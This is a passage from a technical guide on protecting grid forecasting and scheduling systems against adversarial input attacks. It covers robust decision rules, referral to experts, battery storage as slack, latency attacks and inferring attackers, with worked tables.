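Suppose the forecast is 120 megawatts but could be off by up to 20. Each missing megawatt costs €300, and each unneeded one costs €100.

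| Extra power scheduled | Excess if the forecast is exact | Excess if errors can reach 20 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €3,000 |
| 5 MW, best for errors up to 10 MW | €500 | €1,500 |
| 7.5 MW, chosen by GARO | €750 | €750 |
| 10 MW, best for errors up to 20 MW | €1,000 | €0 |

The excess is never larger at error sizes in between, so the GARO schedule can lose at most €750 compared with a planner who knew the error size. Kurtz and van Parys point out that this figure will be large if no single decision does well at every error size.

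They also warn against choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case regret over a range. This criterion gives weight to favourable outcomes as well as bad ones. In their hub example, the resulting decision had a higher worst-case cost than trusting the forecast.

### Checks, defaults and referral

Input checks reduce the attack budget, which is an assumption in the threat-model checklist. An operator can also check the decision before acting on it. Birbil and Chi's method estimates how often random input errors would break a limit, and can also generate typical examples of the errors that would. If nearly all the examples involve a high load reading, the operator knows to confirm the load reading.

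When a check fails, the system could fall back on a fixed safe decision, but Wong and colleagues argue that some tasks have none. The safest response to a speed-limit sign on a motorway depends on the car ahead and whether the driver needs to change lane. A grid has a more natural default, such as running an extra generator. But an attacker who can set off the alarm at will can force the operator to pay for that generator, so the acceptance test should include this cost.

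Another option is to refer doubtful cases to a person or a second model. Some systems learn when to do this, an approach called learning to defer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can target the referral step too, by altering inputs to send cases to the wrong expert or overload the experts.

*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to systems that learn to predict and to refer at the same time. It used two attacks, one meant to cause as much harm as possible and the other meant to force a randomly chosen outcome, either a label or a referral to a particular expert. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in per cent.

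| Task and training | Clean | Attack for greatest harm | Attack for a chosen outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 82.7 | 27.5 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR10, adversarial | 75.6 | 52.0 | 68.7 |
| Skin images, ordinary | 83.4 | 30.8 | 27.1 |
| Skin images, adversarial | 81.8 | 71.1 | 80.7 |

Adversarial training of the referral system helped a great deal, but the table probably overstates accuracy under attack. With ordinary training, an attack free to cause any harm did less damage on both tasks than one tied to a random outcome. The freer attack should always do at least as much damage, so its search for the greatest harm missed worse inputs.

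This training also takes a lot of compute, because the developer runs a separate attack for every possible outcome. With ten labels, three experts and ten PGD steps, each example takes 131 passes through the network, compared with 11 for ordinary adversarial training. All the experts were neural networks or simulations, so the experiments did not test how well people would handle the referred cases.

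A fixed rule based on the decision margin avoids some of this risk. If no attack can shift the forecast by more than 8 megawatts, the operator can refer every decision with a margin of 8 megawatts or less for review and safely accept the rest. An attacker can still cause unnecessary referrals. The rule also depends on a reliable limit on the shift, and adversarial training can lower that limit so that fewer decisions need review.

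### Physical slack

A system with spare equipment can absorb some wrong decisions. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022) simulated attacks on load forecasts for the Texas grid, using 2012 data. A 5 per cent attack raised quarterly generation costs by 17 per cent. When wind supplied more than 40 per cent of the power, the increase was 23 per cent.

With batteries in the simulation, the attack increased the cost only slightly. The paper doesn't report what percentage of the damage the batteries prevented, and it puts the damage without them at $20 million in the abstract but $200 million in the main text. The batteries could supply 16,000 megawatts, against a peak demand of more than 80,000. Few operators would buy that much storage for security alone, but those who already have it may need less adversarial training.

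Later work also uses storage for protection, though against other attacks. *Robust Optimal Power Flow Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) plans a schedule, finds the most damaging attack on small local generators, then uses fast-responding storage to limit the disruption. *Participation of battery energy storage system in load frequency control* (2026) reports that detecting and countering false data at the batteries, rather than at the generators, minimises the effect on the grid's frequency.

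Batteries can also give attackers a new target. Berkeley Lab's *SPADES Y3 Final Report with Appendices* points out that storage can either draw or supply power, which creates opportunities for attack that solar panels don't. An operator who relies on batteries during an attack therefore has to secure the battery controls as well.

### Attackers outside the threat model

Some attackers want to make a system slow and energy-intensive, rather than cause a wrong forecast or a poor decision. *AESOP* (2026) describes such attacks on chains of models. In a wildlife-monitoring system that detects animals and then classifies them, the attacks raised the processing time from 21 milliseconds to 8.8 seconds and the energy used per image from 0.04 to 1,720 joules. If an optimiser has to deliver a schedule by a deadline, a similar delay could leave the operator without one. Regret does not measure this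 delay, so the developer also needs a time limit and a plan for what happens when the system exceeds it.

A threat model can also describe the right kind of attack but the wrong attacker. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, propose studying the attacker instead of only the attack. They describe an attacker by what it believes about the predictor, $K$, which changes it can make, $C$, and what it wants, $O$. After observing changes $\delta_i$ to inputs $x_i$, the defender looks for the attacker whose best attacks $\delta^*$ would have been most similar:

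$$\min_{K,C,O}\ \sum_i\big\|\delta_i-\delta^*(x_i;K,C,O)\big\|.$$

Different attackers can produce the same attack. An attacker who falsifies temperatures but not wind speeds may be unable to reach the wind data, or may believe that wind hardly affects the forecast. Choi and colleagues proved that, for linear predictors, a defender cannot tell from a single attack which explanation is right. Even if the defender knows two of the three descriptions of the attacker exactly, some version of the third always fits the attack.

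More observations help with some predictors. When the predictor was a quadratic function of its inputs, the method recovered the attacker's aims and abilities almost perfectly on artificial data. It recovered the attacker's beliefs much less accurately, and increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 barely helped.

A defender may not need to infer the attacker accurately. Choi and colleagues trained predictors against the attacker they had inferred and compared the results with training against the real one. In most tests, training against the inferred attacker gave 90 to 100 per cent of the possible improvement. This was true on handwritten digits even though the method had learned almost nothing about the attacker's beliefs.

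However, the possible improvement was often small, and for attackers with unknown abilities it was too small to measure reliably. The method also requires both the original and the altered inputs, and assumes the defender knows the general form of the attacker's problem. A grid operator might meet the first requirement after an incident by comparing the false readings with those from a second weather service. The method is therefore better suited to revising a threat model after an attack than to writing the first one.

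### How a second protection reduces the training

The linear forecaster from the earlier example shows how protections combine. Its weights have absolute values that add up to 400 megawatts. In one hour, its forecast is 3 megawatts above the level at which the operator starts a second generator. Suppose the operator lowers that level by $s$ megawatts as a precaution. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ then cannot keep the generator off if the sum of absolute weights, $W$, satisfies

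$$W\le\frac{3+s}{\varepsilon}.$$

The table gives the largest sum that protects this hour.

| Starting level lowered by | Budget of 0.02 | Budget of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 150 MW | 300 MW |
| 2 MW | 250 MW | 500 MW |
| 5 MW | 400 MW | 800 MW |

Without other protections, adversarial training has to reduce the sum from 400 to 150. If tighter input checks halved the budget, training would only have to reduce the sum to 300. If the operator also lowers the starting level by 2 megawatts, the forecaster needs no adversarial training for this hour, but the second generator sometimes runs when nobody needs it.

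Storage instead lowers the cost of each error. With a regret limit of €400, halving the cost per megawatt of error from €50 to €25 doubles the error that the general bound permits, from 4 megawatts to 8.

Planning for extra demand does not help when shortages and surpluses cost the same. Two protections may also fail together, for example when both weather services take their data from the same airport station. The developer should therefore repeat the acceptance test with each protection switched off in turn, and keep enough adversarial training to make the resulting losses bearable.
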